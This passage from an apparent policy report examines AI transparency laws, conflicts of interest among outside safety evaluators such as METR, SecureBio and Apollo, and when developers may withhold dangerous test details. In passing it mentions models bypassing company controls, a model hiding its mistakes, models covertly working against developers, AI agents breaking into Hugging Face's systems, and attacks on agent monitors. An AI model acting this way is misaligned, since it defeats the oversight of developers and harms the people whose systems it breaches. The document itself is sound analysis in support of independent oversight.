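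In the European Union, developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as a key component of the Code. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that developers make disclosures directly to regulators under the EU's AI Act. This is the main difference from California. Regulators can ask follow-up questions, which readers of a website cannot, but the public may not see what the company told them. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher on their index than others. Most of the difference came from the indicators on how people use models, and the more open companies may simply have been more willing to sign.

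### Financial ties to evaluators

California's SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their financial ties to the people who tested their models and, judging by the published guide, neither does New York's RAISE Act. Under SB 53, a company could apparently write that "two outside organisations took part" without naming them or mentioning that it had paid both. The index sets a higher standard, which includes naming the organisations but not disclosing the amounts paid.

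In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that address AI auditors' conflicts of interest, AB 1405 and SB 813. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises them. Auditors may not accept a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and their reports must describe the audit's limitations. Auditors who apply for an optional state credential must also report each year to a state agency and the legislature on funding that bears on their independence.

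These laws fill only part of the gap. Companies do not have to hire an auditor, and auditors will not need to register until 2029. The rules cover audits of whether a company has the controls that state law requires, so they may not apply to a firm that only writes biology questions for a model report. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits of compliance from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

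Critics of SB 53 consider outside checks more important than additional disclosures. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without strong third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes a report commissioned by California's governor, which cites the tobacco industry as proof that companies can mislead the public even when good evidence is available. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, made the same point in CBS News's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, saying that the industry could not be left to grade its own homework.

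The rules may soon change again. In February 2026, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that a federal push for one national AI policy threatened SB 53. In November, by contrast, California recommended further safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

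### Models that companies use internally

A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. The model could cause harm during this internal use, for example by bypassing the company's controls on what it may do. A model report published on release day comes too late to warn anyone about this risk.

Both states address internal use, but the public will see little of the results. In California, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they assess and manage the risks of internal use. They send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these risk assessments public, but the final version keeps them confidential and exempts them from the state's public records law.

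Under guidance from New York's regulator, large developers should file a summary within 30 days of the end of each quarter, although they can agree a different schedule with the state. The summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by the end of April, so a company that began using a risky model on 2 January could wait almost four months before reporting it in a routine summary. A serious incident would still have to be reported by the much shorter deadline.

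Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of an unreleased model could help thieves and competitors. But California could still publish each quarter how many companies had filed a summary and whether any had reported a serious risk. The state already plans a similar annual report on safety incidents, which will combine and anonymise them.

### Why companies leave things out

Companies rarely explain why a particular detail is missing, so most accounts of their motives are informed guesses. However, some companies that declined to take part in the index told Wan and colleagues why. One did not consider itself an AI developer, another was too busy to prepare a report, and a third thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which contradicts the third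 company's reason.

Lack of time is a more reasonable excuse, especially for a small team. McCaslin and colleagues reply that their criteria mostly concern work the testers have already done, and that a few sentences are often enough. They also supply a template of about three pages. Some missing details take almost no time to add, such as the number of questions in a published test or human experts' scores on it. A company that has never tested human experts would need longer to report their performance, but it can explain why it did not test them.

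Safety is the best reason for leaving something out of a report. A test question about a dangerous virus may itself contain dangerous information, and a full account of how testers got past a safeguard could help others do the same. STREAM allows a company to omit the sensitive part, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. In an example question, the company can black out the name of the virus and the key steps while leaving enough for readers to judge the difficulty. OpenAI did this in a 2024 publication, but left example questions out of the o3 report a year later.

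Companies may also fear that published questions will enter the training data of later models, which would then answer them from memory. This is a serious objection to publishing a whole test, but it is weak when only one question is published. If a model memorised one of Anthropic's 33 questions, its score would rise by at most three percentage points, and Anthropic could avoid even that by dropping the question from future tests.

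The methods for getting the best performance from a model may be trade secrets. Reed and colleagues suggest the same remedy as for dangerous details: an independent party checks the methods and vouches for them. This works only if readers trust that party, so they would need to know who paid it.

Wan and colleagues suspect that companies also report less about risks because they fear lawsuits. Good results on mathematics help to sell a model, while a published list of its dangers could help the lawyers of someone it later harmed. If they are right, simply asking companies to disclose more will have little effect. California's new audit law may change this incentive slightly, because a court can consider the fact that a company had an audit, though the audit does not decide the case. However, Wan and colleagues offer no direct evidence about motives, and scores vary widely between companies,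 which suggests that legal risk still leaves them a good deal of choice about what to disclose.

Some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and may worry that naming a decisive score in advance would limit their judgment. Reed and colleagues accept that this approach can be justified while the science is uncertain. They ask only that a company give an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk, which it could revise later if it explained why. Halden AI could do this in one sentence, by stating that it would have delayed the release if the chatbot had beaten the students and two outside biologists had found its answers useful.

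## Reports by outside evaluators

A company's report is easier to trust if an outsider has checked the evidence behind it, but "an outside evaluator reviewed our tests" can describe very different arrangements. If Halden AI wrote this about its new chatbot, staff from an independent charity may have spent four months in its offices, questioned anyone they chose and published their own report. Or Halden AI may have paid a small firm to spend three days with the finished chatbot, then quoted the only favorable sentence from the firm's private memo.

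Readers can tell these cases apart if the evaluator states, besides its results:

- who chose the evaluator, and who chose the questions;
- who paid, and whether the payment depended on the findings;
- what the evaluator could see, whom it could interview, and for how long;
- who could edit, delay or block the report;
- what other financial or personal ties it has to the developer.

The choice of questions matters because companies bring in outsiders for several purposes. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists three, which are confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods, and supplying expertise. If Halden AI has no virologist and hires one to write test questions, it gains expertise, but the virologist may have no view on whether the company was right to release the chatbot.

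METR's review of an Anthropic risk report from October 2025 shows how evaluators can describe their access to unpublished evidence. METR listed the three kinds Anthropic had given it: existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. It also tried to mark each conclusion that drew on this evidence, so readers could tell when they were relying on METR's reading of documents they could not see or on an employee's word.

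### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices

The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for outside evaluators called AEF-1. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit and member of the forum, helped write the standard, and METR contributed to it. SecureBio has published an account of how it applies AEF-1, covering access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, methods and results, and sensitive information.

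SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. It needs the second to find out what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. If a chatbot refuses 190 of 200 questions about viruses, it can score at most 5%, even if it could answer all of them correctly. SecureBio states which versions it had and when. If it thinks its access was insufficient to assess something relevant, it says so in its public report and explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk.

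SecureBio asks for money to cover its costs on some work with for-profit companies and takes no money for other work. Every public report discloses which applies, along with other potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio never accepts payment that depends on the results. This rules out incentives such as a bonus for a clean report, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator next time.

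SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a draft and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results just because the model did badly. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in some ways, particularly in guarding against developers who tune a model to SecureBio's tests. It keeps some tasks private and compares how the model does on these and on the others. If a model solved 70% of the tasks that SecureBio runs for developers but only 50% of equally hard private tasks, SecureBio would have reason to suspect that the first set had leaked. It also gives developers only summary scores, so they cannot tell which tasks to work on.

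These are good rules, but evaluators wrote them for themselves, and readers mostly have to trust that SecureBio follows them. The rules restrict what a developer can remove from a report, but they don't specify what SecureBio will do if a developer can refuse publication altogether, a power that Anthropic has reserved in some of its agreements.

### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, the leading developers signed a one-page accord at the White House that included independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

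Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted more control than this. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

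Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

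Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have favored one side in the negotiations. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The contract is firmer evidence than the sources' accounts, but of a narrower point. Such terms are normal between technology companies and their contractors, but another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information a company regards as a trade secret may be what readers need to judge a risk.

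Evaluators had meanwhile set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to redact parts of their reports, but they may criticise the redactions in public. Those at the highest level also get access similar to an employee's, and have much the same publication rights as those at the middle level.

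METR is the only organisation at the highest level. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Employees may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, but under these it still removed much of the evidence from an assessment that METR published in November.

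Anthropic also requires its evaluators to be independent. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it prevents the six evaluators from asking most of their colleagues to check their reasoning.

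SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting small is sensible when two organisations have little experience of working together, but it also means that SecureBio depends on the company whose report it is reviewing, both to move to a higher level and for approval to publish the review. Readers of a favourable review should know both facts. They should also know if Anthropic ever refuses to approve a review, but the evaluator may not be free to tell them.

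### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

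The four agreements differ considerably. The details below come mainly from company statements quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The table includes Anthropic's arrangements for comparison.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Known limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
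| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with approved employees | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run | After redactions |
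| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated | Some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has published the most about its terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or trade secrets, but again promises not to do so because the information is embarrassing. The promise will be hard to enforce. For example, a training record showing that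 a model had learned to hide its mistakes might be both embarrassing and a genuine trade secret, and OpenAI would decide which to call it.

Apollo also agreed to publish what an OpenAI employee tells its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report that the company declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing but not that it concerned the monitoring system. The rule does protect OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, and an evaluator should want better evidence than one remark.

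Several researchers complained that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". The published terms support him on this point, though he is in dispute with the company and so not neutral.

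OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on some points. It has four assessors inside the company, while Anthropic has given its fullest access to one. It also offers source code where an evaluation needs it, and that code may reveal things about a model's design that Anthropic keeps from METR. The more important difference is what the evaluators may investigate. METR can report on Anthropic's practices in general, but none of the four OpenAI assessments, Mowshowitz notes, checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

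Goodfire's role is the hardest to classify. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal suggests some independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings should still know about OpenAI's interest.

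### The September 2026 dispute over METR

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September, he named METR as an example. Two days later the writer Kevin Bass (2026) posted on X what he described as an audit of Anthropic's finances, and called for a Congressional investigation. He alleged that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success because METR's funders rely on more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares. He wrote that the shares came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and make up most of the portfolio of the charity Good Ventures Foundation. Bass concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". He also accused the same funders of paying for alarming journalism about AI, and described the people at these organisations as one community whose members move between them.

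The post had drawn nearly five million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify the claims. Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Moskovitz largely funds, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

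METR's published policies contradict the claim about the payroll. METR states on its *About METR* page that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its income comes from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. The page names about twenty donors and funds. The list does not include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, but it is incomplete.

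A more careful critic, SE Gyges, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, and traces money from Coefficient Giving to METR through RAND. METR and RAND work together on Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. A donors' initiative arranged about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In September 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave RAND $10 million over three years for its work on Canary, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. Gyges writes that METR has since received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. He suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits that he cannot prove it.

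Bass's argument is a chain of claims, and the evidence for them varies:

| Claim | What is on record | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation owns Anthropic shares | Moskovitz says so | The size of the holding, which Forbes put at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic |
| The shares are worth over $7 billion | Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 | The figure assumes the full 0.8% |
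| They make up most of Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio | Its latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets | The filing does not name Anthropic |
| Money from the same donor reaches METR | Coefficient Giving funded RAND's work on Canary, METR's joint project | Whether the donor intended the money for METR |
| METR therefore goes easy on Anthropic | None of these critics cites direct evidence | The whole claim |

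Even if every link in the chain is real, the financial effect on METR may be small. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Suppose the $10 million from RAND is part of that sum, Anthropic shares make up half of the original donor's assets, and the donor cuts its grants in proportion to its losses. If Anthropic then lost half its value, the donor would lose a quarter of its assets, and METR would lose up to $2.5 million, or about 3.5% of the $71 million. Bass's claim that METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did also looks wrong for Good Ventures, whose tax filing lists hundreds of public stocks.

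This calculation covers only one route. METR also receives money from pooled funds, whose donors its page does not name. The indirect interest could grow as well. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. At the May valuation, it would be worth about $96 billion. METR's ban on donations from employees of AI companies should prevent direct gifts from the co-founders, but much of the money may go to other organisations in the field, including METR's funders and possible future employers of its staff.

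The personal ties are better documented than the financial ones. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it has a stake in the dispute too.) Karnofsky's ties connect Anthropic with a grantmaker, not directly with METR. Gyges quotes a report in which METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. He adds that several prominent METR employees previously held senior roles at Coefficient Giving.

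METR's record does not suggest that it avoids embarrassing Anthropic. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research worried safety researchers. Bass would explain the November assessment by arguing that alarming reports help to sell Anthropic's models. But if reassuring and alarming reports both count as evidence of bias, no report could count against his theory. The vulnerabilities are harder to explain this way, since flaws in a company's security attract few customers. METR could still be biased in subtler ways, for example in which problems it investigates.

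### Four kinds of tie

The dispute mixed up payment, indirect financial interests, friendship and dependence on access. These affect an evaluator in different ways, and disclosure addresses some much better than others.

Payment by the developer is the simplest thing to disclose. METR takes no cash from developers, but it receives what its funding page calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of AI models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has explained that several companies provide these for research even when METR is not evaluating a particular model. This is in-kind support and belongs in a funding statement. Gyges thinks the tokens would be worth many millions of dollars if METR resold them, though he is sure it never would. The more relevant figure is what METR would otherwise have to pay for them, and an estimate from METR would help readers.

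Some evaluators think developers should pay them. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they would in larger, well-established industries. An evaluator that refuses developers' money needs donors instead, and many of the people willing to give millions to AI safety made money from technology or have invested in AI. METR's policy therefore removes a direct tie but makes indirect ones more likely. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common fund for assessments, which would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company.

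The definition of a competing interest sets no limit on how indirect a financial interest can be, and almost everyone in the field has a tie to Anthropic if enough steps are counted. A useful disclosure would therefore include amounts. Readers would learn much more from "About 14% of our new commitments come from a programme whose funder may hold Anthropic shares" than from a list of names or the phrase "on Anthropic's payroll". If the share were 60%, the evaluator would need other donors or should leave the evaluation of Anthropic to somebody else.

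Friendships and marriages are competing interests too, but they can't be measured in money, and publishing the details would invade people's privacy. METR's statement about social ties is unusually candid, but it omits whether any of the six people at Anthropic have such ties. METR could disclose whether any of them has a close friend, partner or former colleague in the teams they assess. Gyges notes that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing somebody they had lived with or dated. The same rule would suit evaluators, but a ban on all acquaintance would be too strict, because few people understand these systems well enough to assess them, and many of those people know one another.

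Dependence on access fits the usual definitions least well. Funding statements and lists of competing interests don't mention an evaluator's hope of keeping its access or getting more. The clearest evidence that this hope affects reports comes from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They investigated an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but the evaluators found gaps in the data and made three visits totaling six days. They did not get a fuller set of transcripts until the third visit. After hearing from OpenAI, they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said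 that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

The evaluators deserve credit for this admission, which is more useful than a statement that they had received no money. Readers still cannot judge how the report would have differed if the evaluators had not had that worry. Refusing payment does not solve the problem, because a charity that takes no money can lose its access as easily as a paid contractor can.

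Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic could remove METR, as Gyges notes, while a bank cannot send its examiners away. A law could give evaluators the same security by requiring developers to admit them and letting a public body choose them. Until then, developers could sign fixed-term contracts that they cannot end because of a finding, and let someone outside the company settle disputes about redactions. They could also give the same risk report to two evaluators with different funders and publish both reviews. If a developer ended an agreement early, the evaluator should at least be free to publish the date and the reason the developer gave.

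## Withholding dangerous or confidential details

A reader who wants to check a safety claim often needs the same details as someone who wants to get around the safeguard. Suppose Halden AI published every request it used to test its filter and marked the ones that got through. Another team could repeat the test, but a fraudster could copy the successful requests. If the company published none of them, readers would have to take its 98% figure on trust.

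Developers and evaluators give three main reasons for withholding details: the details are dangerous, publishing them would spoil the test, or they are trade secrets. Each reason justifies withholding different details from different people, though all three are often grouped together as "sensitive information".

| Reason | Who should not see the details | What it can justify withholding | When it stops applying |
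|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | People who might use them to do harm | Working attacks and steps towards a weapon | When the developer fixes the weakness, though a weapon recipe stays dangerous |
| Spoiling the test | Developers whose models will take the test | Questions and answers | When testers retire the test |
| Trade secrets | Competitors | Training methods, model designs and internal performance figures | When competitors know them anyway |

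The reasons for withholding details can conflict. A developer needs to see a working attack so that it can fix the weakness, but it should not see next year's test questions. None of the three reasons normally justifies withholding the number of requests, the confidence interval or the name of the funder. For example, Halden AI would not help an attacker or a rival by reporting that its filter stopped 49 of 50 requests.

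### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

AI companies set out their own approach to biological tests in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which draws on discussions among the industry body's members. The Forum wants to avoid information that could help someone do harm, and also reports that merely draw attention to the idea of using AI for a biological attack. It sorts the contents of a report into three tiers:

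| Who may see it | Items that normally stay in this tier | Items that may move, depending on the results |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question, scientific field, general methods, participants' expertise, results on public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Detailed methods | Fully specified threat models, detailed analysis, ways of improving the model's performance |
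| The developer and a few others who need the information | Training data, private test sets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

Researchers report limitations publicly because doing so helps readers avoid misinterpreting the results and usually reveals little sensitive information. But if Halden AI announced that it had never tested its filter in Finnish, attackers would know which language to try. It could instead state that it had tested four of the ten languages its customers use most.

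The Forum excludes only "fully specified" threat models from public reports, so it seems to allow an outline. A company could therefore publish the short threat description that STREAM calls for, such as a novice who wants to make a known virus, and share the virus's name and the difficult steps only within the trusted network. For the most severe threats, the Forum would mostly withhold the full threat model even from that network.

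The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The details are then less hazardous, and outsiders need them to check the claim. If a test finds the ability, the company might publish little more than an overall level of risk. This makes sense for safety, but it gives the public less evidence about alarming results than about reassuring ones. Omitting details can also reveal a result. If Halden AI names its model in nine reports but not in the tenth, readers will guess that the tenth result was alarming. Deciding before the test how much to publish would reduce this problem.

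None of the tiers mentions funding or competing interests.

### The Canadian institute's advice

Canada's AI Safety Institute, in its post for ISED, lists three kinds of material to withhold: test sets with hazardous contents, attack findings that would help malicious users, and test questions that might end up in later models' training data. The list does not include trade secrets, but the Forum, whose members have trade secrets to protect, accepts proprietary grounds for keeping some material private.

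The institute also suggests what to publish instead. Evaluators who withhold a hazardous test set should explain how they built and checked it, and could add harmless made-up examples. They can send a working attack to the developer or a government institute, and publish a description too general for anyone to reconstruct the attack.

The Forum would share private tests with developers where this informs a decision, while the Canadian institute prefers that impartial third parties hold them. The Canadian advice is better at keeping a test useful, because a developer who has the questions can generate similar ones for training.

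The institute says how much to hold back is an open question, but thinks that only a large share would reduce the risk much. A large share also makes cheating easier to detect. Suppose a test has 200 questions, split at random, and a model scores 80% on the published ones and 60% on the secret ones. With 20 secret questions, the 95% interval for that 20-point gap runs from about −2 to 42 points, so chance could explain it. With 100 secret questions, it runs from about 8 to 32 points, so the developer would need to explain the gap.

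### Weaker claims for weaker evidence

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (May 2026) argue in the position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that a developer that withholds its test requests, as Halden AI might, should be able to call its filter safe in a scientific paper only if someone independent can check the evidence. They wrote the paper because they think the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce.

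The proposed rules would apply to papers that argue a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. Reporting a test score would not be enough unless the paper used it to support such a conclusion. To stop authors from avoiding the rules by playing down their findings, the proposal also covers any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons, whatever the result.

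Authors would submit a claim inventory that lists each safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to judge it, the remaining uncertainty and the level of disclosure they want. The scope would include the model version, whether the model was tested in real use, and which safeguards were on. Reviewers would treat a claim with a vague scope as limited, even if the authors had published all their data.

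For example, Halden AI might test its filter with 500 requests for help with a biological weapon. The filter lets through three, or 0.6%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1.7%. Before the test, the company decided to release the filter only if the rate was below 2%.

| Level | What Halden AI provides | Who can check it | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | All 500 requests, the grading instructions, the filter's version and the code | Anyone | "The filter lets through fewer than 2% of such requests, which meets our limit for release." |
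| Controlled | The same material to a confidential panel; a summary and the reasons for secrecy to the public | The panel | "A confidential panel found adequate support for our claim that the rate is below 2%, for single requests in English." |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even the panel cannot see the material | Nobody outside the company | "We saw few failures in an internal test, which does not establish that the filter meets our limit." |

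Public disclosure is the default, but these requests probably contain dangerous details, so Halden AI should ask for controlled disclosure. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with the paper. If Halden AI refused to show the panel anything, it could still mention its test as background, but NeurIPS would not accept an empirical safety paper whose main result depended on that test.

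Vishwarupe and colleagues invent a submission in which a panel accepts that a model falls below a danger threshold on 2,400 requests. The panel notes that the AI judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, and that the submitters did not allow for this when comparing the score with the threshold. At that rate, the judge would have misjudged about 192 answers. This might not matter if the model was far below the threshold, but the public summary does not give the margin. Publishing the margin would help readers more than the word "adequately" does, and would probably not help an attacker.

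The proposal also sets too strict a standard for warnings. Researchers who found that a model could help someone build a weapon could not claim that the model had crossed the threshold unless they could show the evidence to a panel. Mistaken reassurance may put a dangerous product on sale, which is worse than the delay a mistaken warning may cause. It would be better to require more evidence for reassurance than for warnings, as the experts cited by the Frontier Model Forum suggest.

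### Objections and replies

Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that dangerous evidence cannot be released. They reply that controlled disclosure does not require publication, and give the example of ethics boards that read patients' records in confidence. This is a good answer for dangerous details and for many trade secrets. It applies less clearly to tests that would be spoiled if their details became known, because the reasons they give for secrecy are misuse, security, privacy and legal risk.

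Developers could also ignore NeurIPS and publish on their own websites. The reply is that companies submit important work to conferences because peer review gives it credibility, and that the rules need only cover work for which they want that credibility. Even if this is right, the rules would have a narrow reach, because they would not cover the model reports and risk reports that companies use to justify releases.

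A related objection is that strict rules would drive companies away from the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies already combine public reports with private disclosure, and can always make a narrower claim. They offer no evidence about how many would stay. NeurIPS could easily find out by introducing the inventory first and counting submissions from developers.

Some researchers may object that repeating a test reveals little about real use, where people and models behave differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that repetition cannot remove this uncertainty, and they want the scope statement to disclose it.

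The last objection is that panel members might leak secrets or favour a company. The proposed protections include fixed terms, records of who opened each file, and a ban on reviewing recent co-authors' work.

### Whether confidential review is practicable

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a pilot with at most five papers a year and estimate that it would take 200 to 300 hours in total. Each paper would need 40 to 60 hours, shared among a panel of five to seven people, so each member would spend roughly 6 to 12 hours on it. The pilot seems feasible but would be hard to expand. If 5% of the 1,282 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted for 2025 had needed a full panel, the ten conferences would have needed about 2,600 to 3,800 hours of expert time. The proposal would save time by letting a single expert review material that is confidential but not dangerous.

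Independent members may be harder to find. The plan excludes academics who have received money from a leading developer in the past two years, but does not address pooled funds. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the suggested hosts for the secret material, runs a fund that takes money from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anonymity is another weak point. The host would know who wrote a paper, while the panel would receive the files without names. But few companies have unreleased frontier models, so an expert given access to one could probably guess which company built it.

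The host, every panel member and NeurIPS would also have to sign confidentiality agreements within the conference's timetable. Vishwarupe and colleagues name several possible hosts but report no agreement with any. They schedule the claim inventory for the first year and the panel for the second, which is sensible because the inventory needs no secure computers or new contracts.

Even a well-run panel cannot fully replace public evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field cannot develop safety standards if it must rely on opaque judgement. An accountant's signature is useful partly because accountants broadly agree on how to check a company's books. But AI researchers have not agreed on how to assess whether a powerful system might escape human control, so two honest panels could read the same files and disagree.

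### The redactions in METR's November 2026 report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a conclusion about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but omits most of the best evidence for it. METR staff studied the question for 11 weeks. They saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

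Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. This work was separate from METR's embedded role at Anthropic, in which the company can require only narrow redactions.

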